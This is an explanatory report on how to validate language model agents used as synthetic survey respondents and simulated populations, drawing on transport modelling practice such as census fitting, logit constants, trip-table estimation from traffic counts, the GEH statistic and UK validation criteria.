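# Validating language model agents that simulate human populations: tests and metrics from transport modelling

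## What does it mean to say that language model agents can stand in for people?

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. In social and market research, a language model agent is a language model prompted or trained to answer or act as a particular person or kind of person. Since the early 2020s, researchers and companies have used these agents as survey respondents, experimental subjects and residents of simulated towns. Agents are quick and cheap to question, and nobody has to recruit them, but the usefulness of their answers depends on how closely they resemble those of the people they replace. Transport modellers have dealt with a similar problem for longer. Since the 1990s they have simulated the travel of whole cities person by person, and they check the results against traffic on real roads.

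### Personas, synthetic samples, digital twins and simulated societies

A persona is the description of a person that goes into the model. It can be a few demographic facts or a long record of someone's answers. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), for example, builds personas from the OECD's survey of adult skills and has the agents judge Canada's national AI strategy.

When a researcher puts the same question to many agents, their answers form a synthetic sample, which much of the literature calls a silicon sample. Heartland Forward's *Topline Results Maternal Health Poll* (2026) reports that 78.8% of respondents support more federal funding to reduce maternal mortality in the United States. The respondents were agents that the start-up Aaru generated. In explaining why it does not collect "synthetic polls", 50+1 pointed out that Axios had covered the release like any other poll.

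A digital twin is an agent built from one real person's data and meant to answer as that person would. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, asked each of 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions, which took an average of 2.42 hours per person. They built twins from most of the answers and held back the rest to test whether the twins could predict them.

Agents in a simulated society also interact with one another. *Generative Agents* (2023) placed 25 of them in a virtual town called Smallville and tracked how news of a Valentine's Day party and a mayoral candidacy spread among them. Later projects are much larger; one simulated a universal basic income in a society of more than 10,000 agents.

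### The early statement of the idea

The argument for synthetic samples took its current form in *Out of One, Many* (2023), by Lisa Argyle and colleagues. For each participant in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters, they wrote a short first-person backstory giving the participant's race, gender, age, ideology, party and a few other facts. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, then completed a sentence about how that person had voted.

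Argyle and colleagues base their case on a property they named algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in human subgroups. On this view, a model contains many different patterns of opinion, and a suitable backstory selects the pattern of one group. They set four criteria: generated answers should be indistinguishable from human ones, a reader should be able to infer the backstory from the answer, the answer should follow naturally from the backstory, and the associations among attitudes, demographics and behaviour should match those in human data. They set no numerical thresholds because, they argued, the right statistic depends on the data, so each later user has had to decide what counts as a pass.

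The method itself fits in one line. Let V be a vote and B a background. Then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

where the sum runs over all backgrounds. The survey supplies P(B), how common each background is among voters. The model supplies P(V | B), how people of that background vote. Taking P(B) from a representative survey repairs one fault of language models, which is that the people who write on the internet are a skewed selection of the public. It does nothing for the other term. If the model is wrong about how churchgoing independents vote, knowing exactly how many of them there are does not help.

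The results were good for their time. In 2012 GPT-3 put Mitt Romney's vote share at 39.1%, against 40.4% among the survey's respondents. It put Donald Trump's at 43.2% against 47.7% in 2016, and at 47.2% against 41.2% in 2020, so the error in the overall share grew from about one point to six. Oddly, the correlation between each respondent's vote and the vote GPT-3 predicted from that respondent's backstory rose slightly over the same elections, from 0.90 to 0.92 to 0.94. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, which may explain the larger error in 2020, but the 2020 backstories also lacked two facts that the earlier ones had, so the cause is uncertain. The correlations were high partly because the backstories included party and ideology, which largely determine how an American votes, and GPT-3 matched the votes of pure independents poorly.

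### Four claims

The phrase "agents can stand in for people" covers at least four things, and a simulation can evidently get better at one while it gets worse at another.

One is that the agents, taken together, reproduce a population's distribution of answers. Anyone who publishes a synthetic poll makes this claim.

Another claim, made by the makers of digital twins, is that an agent predicts what a given person will answer. A simulation can do this well and still get the distribution of answers wrong, or the reverse. Suppose 60 people in a group of 100 would answer yes to a question and 40 would answer no. A simulation that assigns 60 yeses and 40 noes at random has a perfect distribution but gets only about 52 individuals right on average. A simulation that answers yes for everybody gets 60 individuals right but describes a unanimous public. Simulations with thin personas come close to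 the second case. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 Americans on the General Social Survey, a standard US survey of attitudes. Agents given only demographic facts matched 60.4% of people's answers, compared with 59.3% for giving every person the sample's most common answer.

Another claim is that agents reproduce the effect of an intervention, such as a message, a price or a new rule, which is measured as a difference. If 40% of patients collect a prescription without a reminder and 45% with one, a simulation that gives 40% and 60% has the right starting point but an effect four times too large. A simulation that gives 70% and 75% has the level badly wrong but the effect exactly right. The second simulation is more useful to a pharmacy choosing between reminders. *Using AI to Simulate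 the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) lists exaggerated effects among the known faults of prompted models, and both Park and colleagues and Toubia and colleagues score treatment effects separately from individual answers.

The last claim is that agents reproduce what happens when many people interact, such as how a rumour spreads, how a market moves or where a traffic jam forms. Small errors can compound over many interactions. If each person who hears some news passes it on to 1.1 others, one listener leads to fewer than three new listeners in the tenth round of retelling. At 1.3 others, the tenth round reaches almost fourteen. The Smallville experiment measured outcomes of this kind. The density of the town's social network, meaning the share of possible acquaintances that exist, rose from 0.167 to 0.74 over two simulated days, and only 1.3% of the agents' 453 answers about whom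 they knew were invented. The 1.3% figure checks the agents' answers against the events of the simulation. There is no real Smallville whose network density could be compared with 0.74, so the experiment supports the town's believability but leaves its accuracy open.

A single accuracy figure does not show which of these claims it supports, and buyers now pay a good deal on the strength of such figures. Simile, a company that Joon Sung Park co-founded while finishing his Stanford doctorate on such agents, announced $200 million of new funding at a $2 billion valuation in July 2026 and has run 400,000 twins for the pharmacy chain CVS Health, according to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Simile's competitor Aaru raised money in December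 2025 at a headline valuation of $1 billion, on annual recurring revenue of under $10 million. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) gives Simile's accuracy as 85% to 99% and notes that this is the company's own figure. The range could describe how well the twins match individuals or how well they match totals, which are very different achievements. Gallup, which works with Simile, is more careful. It tests simulated answers at the level of the respondent, the survey and the population, and has so far called the population results close enough to justify further exploration.

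It also matters whether agents are compared with what people say or with what they do. Aaru's co-founder Ned Koh cites a survey of 3,600 people by the accounting firm EY, in which 82% said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. Koh says the real figure is 20% to 30%, and that roughly 40% of Aaru's agents said they would, without having seen the survey results. On these figures, the agents were 42 points from the survey but only 10 to 20 points from actual behaviour, while the human respondents were more than 50 points from it. Koh is selling the product, but the difficulty is real, because a survey records what people say they will do. Transport modellers mostly have firmer evidence, such as traffic counts, which record trips that vehicles have made.

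### How a transport microsimulation works

A microsimulation simulates each person or vehicle separately and adds up the results. Transport researchers often call their microsimulations agent-based models, but the "agents" are usually a few numbers and equations, with no language model involved.

The modeller starts with a synthetic population, a list of artificial people and households whose totals match census figures, such as the number of pensioners and two-car households in each district. Each artificial person then receives a schedule for the day, for example to leave home, drop a child at school, work, shop and return. The model assigns each trip a destination, a mode of travel and a route, then moves everyone through the road and transit network at once. If too many drivers use one bridge, a queue forms and lengthens their journeys, and some of them change their plans on the next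 run.

The choices usually come from equations with a short list of parameters. Take a commuter with a car and a bus to choose from, and suppose that each minute of travel lowers an option's score by 0.04 and each dollar by 0.2 (the numbers are invented). A car trip of 30 minutes costing $4 scores −2.0, and a bus trip of 45 minutes costing $2 scores −2.2. With C and B for the two scores, a common formula gives the probability of driving as

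exp(C) / (exp(C) + exp(B)),

which comes to 55%. Make the bus free and its score rises to −1.8, so the probability of driving falls to 45%. Anyone who doubts that forecast can go to the 0.2 and argue about it. Liu, Yang and Yin (2025), in *Toward LLM-Agent-Based Modeling of Transportation Systems*, object that equations like this assume rational travellers with stable preferences, which real travellers often are not, and they propose language model agents as a replacement.

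MATSim, a widely used microsimulation, shows how the parts fit together. Patwary, Ciari and colleagues, in *Bridging AI and Traffic Simulation*, describe a loop in which the program simulates everyone's day, scores each person's plan, lets some people change theirs, and repeats until the scores settle. They had a language model write some of the changed plans, deciding when and where 5,345 drivers of electric cars in a Montreal scenario should charge. Of the model's 909 usable plans, 17.3% survived to the end of the simulation, compared with 12.6% of plans from a random scheduler. But MATSim's own score determined which plans survived, and the comparison used no records of real charging. A plan can score well even if no driver in Montreal would follow it, so the experiment doesn't test any of the four claims.

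The older method, still common in planning offices, is the four-step model. It divides a city into zones and works with totals. It estimates how many trips start and end in each zone, how many go from each zone to each other zone, what share go by car, bus or other modes, and which routes they take. If zone 12 sends 300 morning trips to the centre and 60% go by car, the model puts 180 car trips on the roads between them. The model doesn't represent the individuals making those trips, so a parent who drives to work because they drop a child at school on the way appears as two unrelated trips. If the school closes, the model has no direct way to let that parent switch to the bus.

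Microsimulations can handle such a case, but they need a lot of data. Calibrating SimMobility, for example, takes demographic surveys, household travel surveys, taxi GPS records and transit smartcard data, all for the region being modelled. Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 report in which only 16% of US metropolitan planning agencies had plans to move beyond four-step models in the near future, though by 2023 agencies in north Texas and southern California were adopting or trying out agent-based ones. Language model agents appeal to Liu and colleagues partly because they might need little local calibration. That would reduce the cost of building a model, but an agency would still need local travel data to check it against.

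### What transport has to offer, and where the comparison fails

Transport modelling is a useful precedent because its models simulate individuals, as language model agents do, and because public bodies use the forecasts to decide on roads, rail lines and tolls that are expensive and hard to undo. The models' output can also be checked against traffic counts, the numbers of vehicles that observers or sensors record passing a point in a given period. The synthetic population corresponds to P(B) in Argyle and colleagues' formula, and the choice equations correspond to P(V | B).

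The comparison is weaker in other places. An artificial resident in a transport model does not copy a real person, so transport modellers rarely have to show that they can predict a named person's behaviour, and their tests are more relevant to distributions, interventions and interactions than to digital twins. A transport model also has a known structure and parameters that its users can list, while a language model has billions of parameters, none of which represents a quantity such as the value of a bus fare. The most awkward difference is that a language model's training text may contain the answers to the test. The questions that Toubia and colleagues held out include classic experiments in the psychology of judgment, such as the "Linda" problem of the early 1980s. Each participant's own response was new to the model, but textbooks have printed the usual result for decades, so reproducing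 the average effect is weaker evidence for a twin than predicting the individual's response.

This report uses four terms from transport practice. Calibration is adjusting a model until its output matches chosen observations. Validation is testing a model against observations not used to build or calibrate it. Held-out data are observations the modeller sets aside during building and calibration to use for validation. A backcast is a model run for a year before the base year (the year whose observations the model was calibrated to match), compared with observations from that earlier year.

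The terms apply to language models with little change. A researcher who rewrites a persona prompt until the agents reproduce last year's poll has calibrated them, and their agreement with that poll is no longer evidence that they would have reproduced it without that tuning.

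## How do transport modellers make a simulated population match a real one?

Transport modellers calibrate a microsimulation in stages. They fit the simulated residents to the census, then the residents' choices to a travel survey, then the resulting trips to traffic counts. At any stage, quite different models can match the data equally well, even when the match is excellent. Simulations that use language model agents have the same problem.

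### Fitting the residents to the census

A census office publishes totals for each district, such as how many households have one person and how many have no car, but far fewer combinations, such as how many one-person households have no car. Individual records contain these combinations, but public samples of them usually cover only 1% to 5% of the population and identify only large areas, according to *A large language model framework for sample-free population synthesis* (Jones, Dawson and Mills, 2026). Iterative proportional fitting combines the two sources by scaling the sample until it adds up to the district totals.

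Suppose a survey reached 100 households in a district of 1,000 (the numbers are invented). According to the census, 500 households have one person and 500 are larger; 300 have no car and 700 have at least one. The modeller scales the sample to match the census counts for household size, then scales the result to match the counts for car ownership. The second scaling slightly throws off the household size counts, so the modeller repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

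| | One person, no car | One person, car | Larger, no car | Larger, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey sample | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| Scaled to household size | 250 | 250 | 83.3 | 416.7 |
| Then scaled to car ownership | 225 | 262.5 | 75 | 437.5 |
| After another round of both | 227.8 | 270.8 | 72.2 | 429.2 |
| Final values | 228.1 | 271.9 | 71.9 | 428.1 |

For example, the sample has 40 one-person households and the district has 500, so the modeller multiplies the sample's number by 12.5. After further adjustments, each of the 20 surveyed one-person households without a car represents about 11 households in the district, so the modeller makes about 11 copies of each.

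All four census totals now match, but the 228 depends on the sample as well as the census. In the sample, half of the one-person households had no car, compared with one in six of the larger ones. Scaling does not change the strength of that association. The odds ratio in the sample, (20 × 50) / (20 × 10) = 5, is still 5 in the last row. If the sample had shown no association, the procedure would have matched the same four totals exactly but produced 150 one-person households without a car instead of 228. A bus operator planning for people who live alone without a car needs to know which figure is right, but cannot tell from the totals.

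Jones and colleagues do without the sample. Their program repeatedly asks a language model for more households, using the gaps between the synthetic population and the published totals to steer its requests. Across 109 countries, the standardised error was 0.003 for gender, 0.026 for household size and 0.128 for age, where 0 is a perfect match. These scores mostly measure agreement with the same kind of totals that the program used to steer its requests. The associations between characteristics now come from what the language model learned in training, and matching the totals tests them no better than before.

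### Fitting the choices to a survey

Most choices in these models follow the formula from the car-and-bus example, known as the logit formula, with one addition: each option has a constant. SANDAG's *Calibration*, a guide from San Diego's regional planning agency, sets out the version its model uses:

P(i) = exp(V_i + α_i) / Σ exp(V_j + α_j)

V is an option's score, as before, α is its constant, and the sum runs over all the options. Modellers fix one option's constant at zero because only differences between scores matter. When an option's model share differs from its observed share, they add ln(observed share / model share) to its constant and run the model again. They have to repeat this because each new constant also changes the denominator.

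If a commuter's car trip scores −2.0 and their bus trip scores −2.2, the formula sends 45% of such commuters by bus. Suppose a survey finds that only 30% take it. The modeller adds a constant of ln(0.30 / 0.45), or about −0.41, to the bus score, which lowers the bus share to 35%. Repeating the adjustment lowers the share to 32%, then 30.5%, and the constant settles at −0.65. At 0.04 per minute, that is equivalent to 16 extra minutes on the bus.

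Nobody measured those 16 minutes, which might stand for waits in the rain, an unreliable timetable or errors in the survey. SANDAG describes the constants as reflecting attributes that the model leaves out, plus measurement error. The constants can be large. In an example from *Mode and Destination Choice*, a chapter by BYU Transpolab, a transport research group at Brigham Young University, the bus has a constant of −4.5 and each minute of travel subtracts 0.05, so the constant has the same effect as 90 minutes of travel.

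A constant can also hide a mistake elsewhere in the formula. Suppose each dollar really lowers a score by 0.05, not 0.2. With a constant of −0.35, the bus still reaches exactly 30%, so both versions fit the survey perfectly. If the city makes the bus free, the version with 0.2 predicts that ridership will rise from 30% to 39%, and the version with 0.05 predicts 32%. The modeller can't tell from the observed share which is right, and needs data in which fares vary between travellers or over time. Errors that constants hide in the base year can show up in another year.

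### From Sacramento to Jacksonville

DaySim is a microsimulation that predicts each resident's whole day of activities and trips. Its developers estimated its coefficients and constants on data from Sacramento, California. The National Academies' *Dynamic, Integrated Model System* (2013) describes how a project team moved it to Jacksonville, Florida.

The team's main source was the Jacksonville part of a 2009 national travel survey, which covered 1,140 households. That was too few to re-estimate all of DaySim's coefficients, so the team mainly adjusted the constants, and the residents' sensitivities to time and cost were largely carried over from Sacramento. The team worked through the choices in order, from where people work and how many cars they own to how they travel and when, because changes to earlier choices affect all the later ones.

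DaySim's totals were close to the survey's. It produced 4.157 million trips a day, against 4.165 million in the survey, and an average journey to work of 12.5 miles, against 13.0. Its simulated people drove alone on 56.4% of trips, against 52.8% in the survey.

The model matched the survey poorly on social and recreational trips. Residents drove alone on 43.7% of these trips in the model and 24.3% in the survey, and they walked on 5.2% in the model and 26.7% in the survey. The overall share stayed close because the model erred in the other direction on trips such as taking children to school or going out to eat. The survey was small and its figures are rough, but that is unlikely to explain a fivefold gap in walking. This version would have badly misled anyone who used it to plan footpaths to parks. The team presented the results as an initial calibration and recommended more work on several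 parts.

Traffic shows a similar pattern. The simulated total across 710 places where the state had counted vehicles was 3.4% too high. The root mean square error, which squares the error at each place so that overcounts and undercounts cannot cancel, was 38.6% of the average count. In the simulation, local streets carried about half the traffic they should have.

### Fitting the trips to traffic counts

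Many transport models also contain an origin-destination table, which lists how many trips go from each zone to each other zone. Collecting one directly is expensive. Willumsen (1978), in *Estimation of an O-D Matrix from Traffic Counts*, described the methods then in use, including roadside interviews with perhaps one driver in five and teams of people noting down number plates. Traffic counts are far cheaper, so modellers look for a table that would produce the observed counts.

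For each counted road a, the table has to satisfy

count on a = Σ p(i, j, a) × T(i, j),

where T(i, j) is the number of trips from zone i to zone j and p(i, j, a) is the share of them that use road a. Each independent count supplies one equation. A study area with 100 zones has 9,900 unknown entries, and no city counts traffic at 9,900 independent places. Some counts add nothing, too. If two roads merge into a third with no turnings in between, the count on the third is the sum of the other two.

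In a small example, towns A and B each send out 100 drivers in the morning, towns X and Y each receive 100, and all the roads meet at one junction.

| | Separate table: to X | Separate table: to Y | Mixed table: to X | Mixed table: to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| From B | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Observers on all four roads count 100 cars whether the separate table, the mixed table or any table in between, such as 80 and 20, is true. Now suppose the road from the junction to X closes, and the only other way to X is a lane that starts in A. Under the separate table, 100 drivers from A take the lane and the closure doesn't affect anyone from B. Under the mixed table, 50 drivers from B have to go through the middle of A to reach the lane. The council in A can't work out from the counts, however accurate they are, whether to expect drivers from B.

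To choose one table, the modeller has to add an assumption or earlier data. Willumsen's method picks the table that individual trips could produce in the greatest number of ways, which here is the mixed table. A related method by Henk Van Zuylen starts from an earlier table, such as an old survey, and changes it as little as the counts permit. If the old survey had 80 and 20, the method keeps those figures. *The most likely trip matrix estimated from traffic counts* (Van Zuylen and Willumsen, 1980) presents both methods and tests them on artificial data, where both performed reasonably well. Van Zuylen had already found in a small example that how good the result was depended heavily on how good the earlier table was.

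Traffic counts determine only sums of trips, and there are usually far more kinds of trip than counts. Modellers use assumptions and earlier data to estimate the rest. A close fit to the counts is therefore good evidence about the sums but weak evidence about the trips that make them up.

Willumsen found no study that compared an estimated table with a complete real one, because nobody had a complete real one. Researchers compared predicted with observed traffic instead. In one test on an artificial network, where the true table was known, errors were about 3% for road traffic and about 16% for the table.

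As a safeguard, the procedure in the UK Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M3.1 Highway Assignment Modelling* has the modeller validate the trip table both before and after adjusting it to the counts. *How to get matrix development outputs for UK Department for Transport standards*, a guide from the traffic software company Aimsun, lists how far the adjustment may go before the modeller has to investigate. For example, a plot of the adjusted entries against the originals should have a slope between 0.98 and 1.02, and the average trip length should change by no more than 5%. If the modeller can match the counts only by rewriting the table, something was wrong with the table or the counts.

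### What plays the part of the constants for language model agents

Someone calibrating language model agents has at least five things to adjust. Rewording the prompt is the simplest. Changing the persona weights, meaning how many agents of each kind there are, is the equivalent of scaling to the census. Sampling settings, above all the temperature, control how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Fine-tuning trains the model further on observed answers and so changes its parameters. A program can also search for adjustments, usually extra pieces of prompt, that bring the output closer to chosen statistics. (Correcting the finished output with a small human sample is a separate technique.)

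Any of these can be used in place of a constant, but they are less precise. Raising the bus constant only makes the bus more attractive, by a known amount, whereas a sentence about disliking crowds might change how an agent travels, where it shops and whether it goes out at all.

### CityReal: calibrating with text

In *CityReal* (2026), Bougie, Ye and Watanabe of Toyota's subsidiary Woven by Toyota simulated 3,000 residents of greater Tokyo with GPT-5.4-mini. They used separate prompts for different kinds of decision, such as planning the day, choosing a place and choosing how to get there. To calibrate the agents, the program adds a short piece of text, which the researchers call an adapter, to each agent's prompts.

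All adapters start empty, and the program simulates 500 agents who cover the main ages, occupations and household types. One language model compares the resulting statistics with real ones and proposes edits, each of which names a group of agents, a kind of decision and a direction, such as a stronger preference for walking. Another language model rewrites the adapter of each agent in the group to express this as a mild tendency. The program rejects drafts that contain clock times, exact distances or words such as "always". It then reruns and scores the simulation, and a tree search selects which sequence of edits to extend, for at most 20 rounds. Each of the remaining 2,500 agents receives the adapter of the most similar agent among the 500. The whole calibration cost about $248.

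The score measures each mismatch relative to its size before calibration, then averages across the measures. It also penalises agents repeatedly interrupting their activities because of hunger or exhaustion, and a population whose decisions have become more than 20% less varied. These precautions are sensible because a search could otherwise match Tokyo's averages by making everyone behave like the average person.

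Bougie and colleagues measure fit by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Without the adapters, it was 0.066 for time use, measured against Japan's 2021 national time-use survey, and 0.058 for the shares of each means of transport. With them, it fell to 0.0016 and 0.0021. But the researchers call these two measures "the calibrated population targets", so the figures show how well the search met its own targets, like the total number of trips in Jacksonville. This is still true for the 2,500 agents that took no part in the search, because they have to match the same statistics.

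Other scores use separate data. The researchers compared crowding in the Shibuya district with smartphone locations, and the popularity of places with Google Maps ratings (a rough stand-in for visits). They also gave agents the profiles of respondents from a 1,200-person survey in Japan and had the agents report their well-being on a five-level scale. On a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and weights each level equally, CityReal scored 0.43, compared with 0.38 for its predecessor, CitySim, and 0.45 for XGBoost, a conventional statistical method trained on real activity data.

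These adjustments do not identify the behaviour behind the transport shares. If too many agents drive, an edit that favours walking or one that favours nearer destinations could correct the shares, but the two simulated versions of Tokyo would respond differently to a new railway line. Bougie and colleagues warn that the adapters may need recalibrating for another city.

### CALM: a language model inside a choice model

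*CALM* (Cheng, 2026) keeps the logit formula and adds a language model before it. The language model proposes a traveller's activities and a list of ways to travel, the program checks that the plan is possible, and the formula, with its constants, determines the choice. Everyone then travels through a simple network of 13 zones, and the results affect the next simulated day.

Cheng used data from New York City's 2024 mobility survey, fitting the constants on 2,382 respondents and scoring the result on 986 others. Splitting by person was the right decision, because one person's trips resemble each other and a split by trip would have put the same commuter in both groups. For the 986, the divergence in transport shares fell from 0.156 before calibration to 0.004 after.

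CALM's split is clearer than CityReal's, but the test is still easy. The held-out people answered the same survey in the same city in the same year, and six constants are enough to reproduce the shares of seven means of transport. A rule that has travellers keep to a habitual choice drawn from the survey scored 0.011. Fitting the shares also did little to make other behaviour realistic. In a run where the divergence was only 0.001, the simulated trip times were on average 1.33 interquartile ranges from the real ones, so the average error was larger than the spread of the middle half of real trips.

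That run did not use a language model. When Cheng added GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, the divergence in transport shares rose to between 0.036 and 0.045, and the error in trip times fell only to about 1.23. Travellers also changed their means of transport less often between trips, but Cheng gives no rate for real New Yorkers, so it's unclear whether this is an improvement. Cheng had fixed the constants beforehand. Refitting them with the language model in place might close some of the gap, as might using a stronger model.

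The constants did not determine how simulated travellers responded to a change. Cheng tested increasing rain on the plain choice model and on a version with a simple scripted planner, using the same constants in both. Walking fell from 42% of trips to 38% in the choice model, and from 55% to zero with the scripted planner.

### Do the settings do what the researcher expects?

Calibration assumes that changing a setting in one direction moves the output in a predictable direction. In *Calibrating the Instrument*, Degli Esposti (2026) tested this for agents running on a DeepSeek model, but did not compare them with humans. He invented an Italian town with 120 residents and assigned each resident a score for trust in the municipality. He did not give the model the score, only a life story written to fit it. Each resident rated their trust from 1 to 10, read a municipal notice about the water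 supply, reacted to it over a simulated day and rated their trust again.

The life stories worked, with a correlation of about 0.9 between hidden and stated trust. Bad news lowered trust by 1.65 points. Changing the temperature from 0.2 to 0.7 made very little difference to these results. This is reassuring about stability, but it also means that temperature would be a poor tool for calibrating such agents.

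Degli Esposti reports that all seven of his criteria passed, but two of them need a closer look. One required the messages to rank in the expected order of effect, and at first they did not (Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.600, with p = 0.136). A notice he had written as mildly good news lowered trust by half a point. He concluded that it was vague and evasive, moved it down the expected order, and wrote a better one, after which the ranking matched almost perfectly. His diagnosis is plausible and he reports both versions openly, but the notice's new position can't count as a successful prediction because he moved it to where the agents had ranked it. Under the other criterion, an irrelevant message counts as harmless if its effect stays under 0.5 points. The strongly positive message would also meet that standard, since its effect was only 0.20 to 0.35 points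 greater than that of sending no message.

These agents respond to bad news in a stable, graded way and hardly respond to good news. The misjudged notice is the more useful finding for anyone hoping to calibrate by rewording prompts, because its author was wrong about the direction of its effect.

### Too detailed to be a model?

Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, in *Too human to model* (2026), argue that the trouble lies deeper than any particular setting. Their example is the Bass model of 1969, which describes how a new product spreads:

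f(t) = (p + q × F(t)) × (1 − F(t))

F is the share of people who already have the product, and f is the rate at which new people adopt it. The parameter p measures how strongly advertising influences adoption, and q measures how strongly existing adopters do. The modeller raises p if real adoption starts earlier than the model predicts, and raises q if it later speeds up more sharply than predicted.

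Zeng and colleagues then imagine replacing the formula with 100 language model agents who talk to each other, with one conversation representing a year of contact. The modeller has to cut the small talk so that the agents reach a decision, and has to give them memories. The agents must also stay in character while changing their minds over decades. A rule that decides the outcome, such as adopting after six advertisements, would make the conversation pointless, though the modeller may be tempted to add one at each step. If the resulting curve is wrong, the modeller has no "clear experimental levers" and can rewrite the prompts, personas or memory system without knowing which of them caused the error. Zeng and colleagues argue that such agents are too detailed to simplify the world and too artificial to explain it.

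Language model agents can reasonably be defended as tools for prediction. Zeng and colleagues rate them as weak for explanation but mixed for prediction, and attribute the dilemmas to a mismatch of tool and purpose, not to an inherent defect. A pharmacy choosing between two reminders doesn't need an explanation if the predictions are reliable. CityReal and CALM also do have parameters that modellers can adjust. And transport planners have for decades used logit constants that are themselves hard to interpret, such as one that stands for 16 unexplained minutes on the bus.

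The reply works for prediction, but it gives up most of the claim to explain anything and leaves calibration as very weak evidence. Two differences from transport models also remain. First, in CALM the constants produced the good fit and the language model made it worse, which is close to what Zeng and colleagues feared about hybrids. Second, a planner who suspects the fare coefficient is wrong can study what happened when fares changed and replace 0.2 with a better number, but an agent has no single number to replace. A defender who relies on prediction therefore needs tests against observations that were not used in calibration.

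## What does agreement with data kept out of calibration show?

Transport modellers most often hold back traffic counts for such tests. Road agencies collect these counts separately from the travel surveys that modellers use to fit people's choices, and many regions count traffic every year. A modeller can adjust the trip table to the counts on some roads, then compare the finished model's traffic with the reserved counts on other roads. The value of a good result depends on how the modeller measures agreement and how much the reserved counts differ from those used in the adjustment.

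### Comparing simulated traffic with counts

The simplest measure is the volume-to-count ratio, which is the model's total traffic on all counted roads divided by the observed total. A ratio close to 1 can hide large errors, because errors on different roads can cancel. *Model Validation and Reasonableness Checking/Assignment*, a guide based on a 2010 manual from the US Federal Highway Administration, gives an example in which the modelled total at a region's count points is 5,611,642 vehicles and the observed total is 5,614,059, a ratio of 0.9996. But the model has about 83,000 vehicles too few on freeways and 82,000 too many on the main surface roads.

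Percentage root mean square error (%RMSE), the measure that the Jacksonville team reported, prevents this. With M for the modelled traffic on a road, C for the count and N for the number of counted roads, it is

%RMSE = 100 × √(Σ(M − C)² / N) / (ΣC / N).

If two roads each carry 1,000 vehicles and the model assigns 800 to one and 1,200 to the other, the overall ratio of modelled to observed traffic is 1, but the %RMSE is 20%.

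Modellers report this figure by class of road because models nearly always fit small roads worse. The Metrolina Regional Model Team, which covers the area around Charlotte, North Carolina, compared its model for 2022 with 3,841 counts that were not used to estimate it. The model's total was 3.5% too low and the %RMSE was 33%. The %RMSE was 56% on roads carrying up to 10,000 vehicles and 15% on roads carrying 50,000 to 100,000. Triangle Modeling and Analytics' *Model Validation* attributes this pattern to counts being more accurate on large roads and regional models representing those roads better. It advises against using such models to predict traffic on local streets.

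A breakdown by type of road is also useful. Across 304 count points on undivided roads with a continuous left-turn lane, the Charlotte model underestimated traffic by 17.5%. Its developer, the software company Caliper, did not consider this a problem because the results by traffic volume were good. For someone planning to widen one of those roads, the 17.5% matters more than the overall 3.5%.

Modellers also compare modelled and observed traffic totals across a screenline, a line drawn right through the study area, often along a river or railway. Suppose five bridges cross the river. If the model puts too much traffic on one bridge and too little on the next but gets the total right, it has about the right number of people crossing but sends them by the wrong routes. If the total is wrong, the error is probably in the trip table, because everyone who crosses has to use one of the five bridges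 and changing their routes cannot correct the total.

### The GEH statistic

Percentages and vehicle numbers can disagree about which error is worse. In the Charlotte model, the 56% error on small roads amounts to about 2,500 vehicles, and the 15% error on large ones to about 9,800. British modellers use a measure that falls between the two, named after the initials of its inventor, Geoffrey E. Havers:

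GEH = √(2(M − C)² / (M + C)),

where M is the modelled and C the observed hourly flow. This is the same as dividing the error by the square root of the average of M and C.

The square root makes sense because of how counts fluctuate. If vehicles arrive independently of one another, the number passing in an hour typically varies by about the square root of its average. A road that averages 100 vehicles an hour will often have 90 or 110, so a model that gives 110 may not be wrong at all. A road that averages 10,000 will typically vary by about 100, or 1%, so a model that gives 11,000 is off by ten times the usual fluctuation. GEH expresses the error in roughly these units. (Real traffic varies more than this, because of weather, roadworks and school holidays.)

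| Observed hourly flow | GEH if the model is 10% too high | GEH if the model is 100 vehicles too high | Overestimate at which GEH reaches 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 8.2 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 1.0 | 5% |

The GEH depends on the unit of time. A model that is 10% too high on a road with 1,000 vehicles an hour scores 3.1, but the same error scores 9.8 if the modeller adds up ten such hours. For a synthetic sample, the GEH would depend on the sample size in the same way. If 45% of agents and 40% of people say yes, the GEH is 0.8 with 100 of each and 7.7 with 10,000 of each, although the agents are no worse.

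### What the British guidance asks for

The Department for Transport sets out its criteria in the May 2026 edition of TAG Unit M3.1.

| Comparison | Criterion | Share of cases that should meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Total across a screenline | Within 5% of the count | All or nearly all (95%) |
| Single road or turning, under 700 vehicles an hour | Within 100 vehicles an hour | Over 85% |
| Single road or turning, 700 to 2,700 | Within 15% | Over 85% |
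| Single road or turning, over 2,700 | Within 400 vehicles an hour | Over 85% |
| Single road or turning, alternative test | GEH under 5 | Over 85% |
| Journey time along a route | Within 15%, or one minute if that is more | Over 85% |

A flow that meets either the vehicle criterion or the GEH criterion is satisfactory. The thresholds are conventions based on experience, and other countries use different ones. ATAP, the Australian guidance, suggests a tolerance of about 20% for hourly flows on single roads and 10% for screenlines.

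The Department asks modellers to report separately on the screenlines whose counts helped to build the trip table, those used to adjust it, and those kept for independent validation. The validation screenlines should generally catch trips within the areas bounded by the calibration screenlines, so that they test movements the adjustment did not directly fix. If a study has too few counts to keep any back, modellers may use them first to test the model and then to refine it, as long as they explain how much the refinement changed the model.

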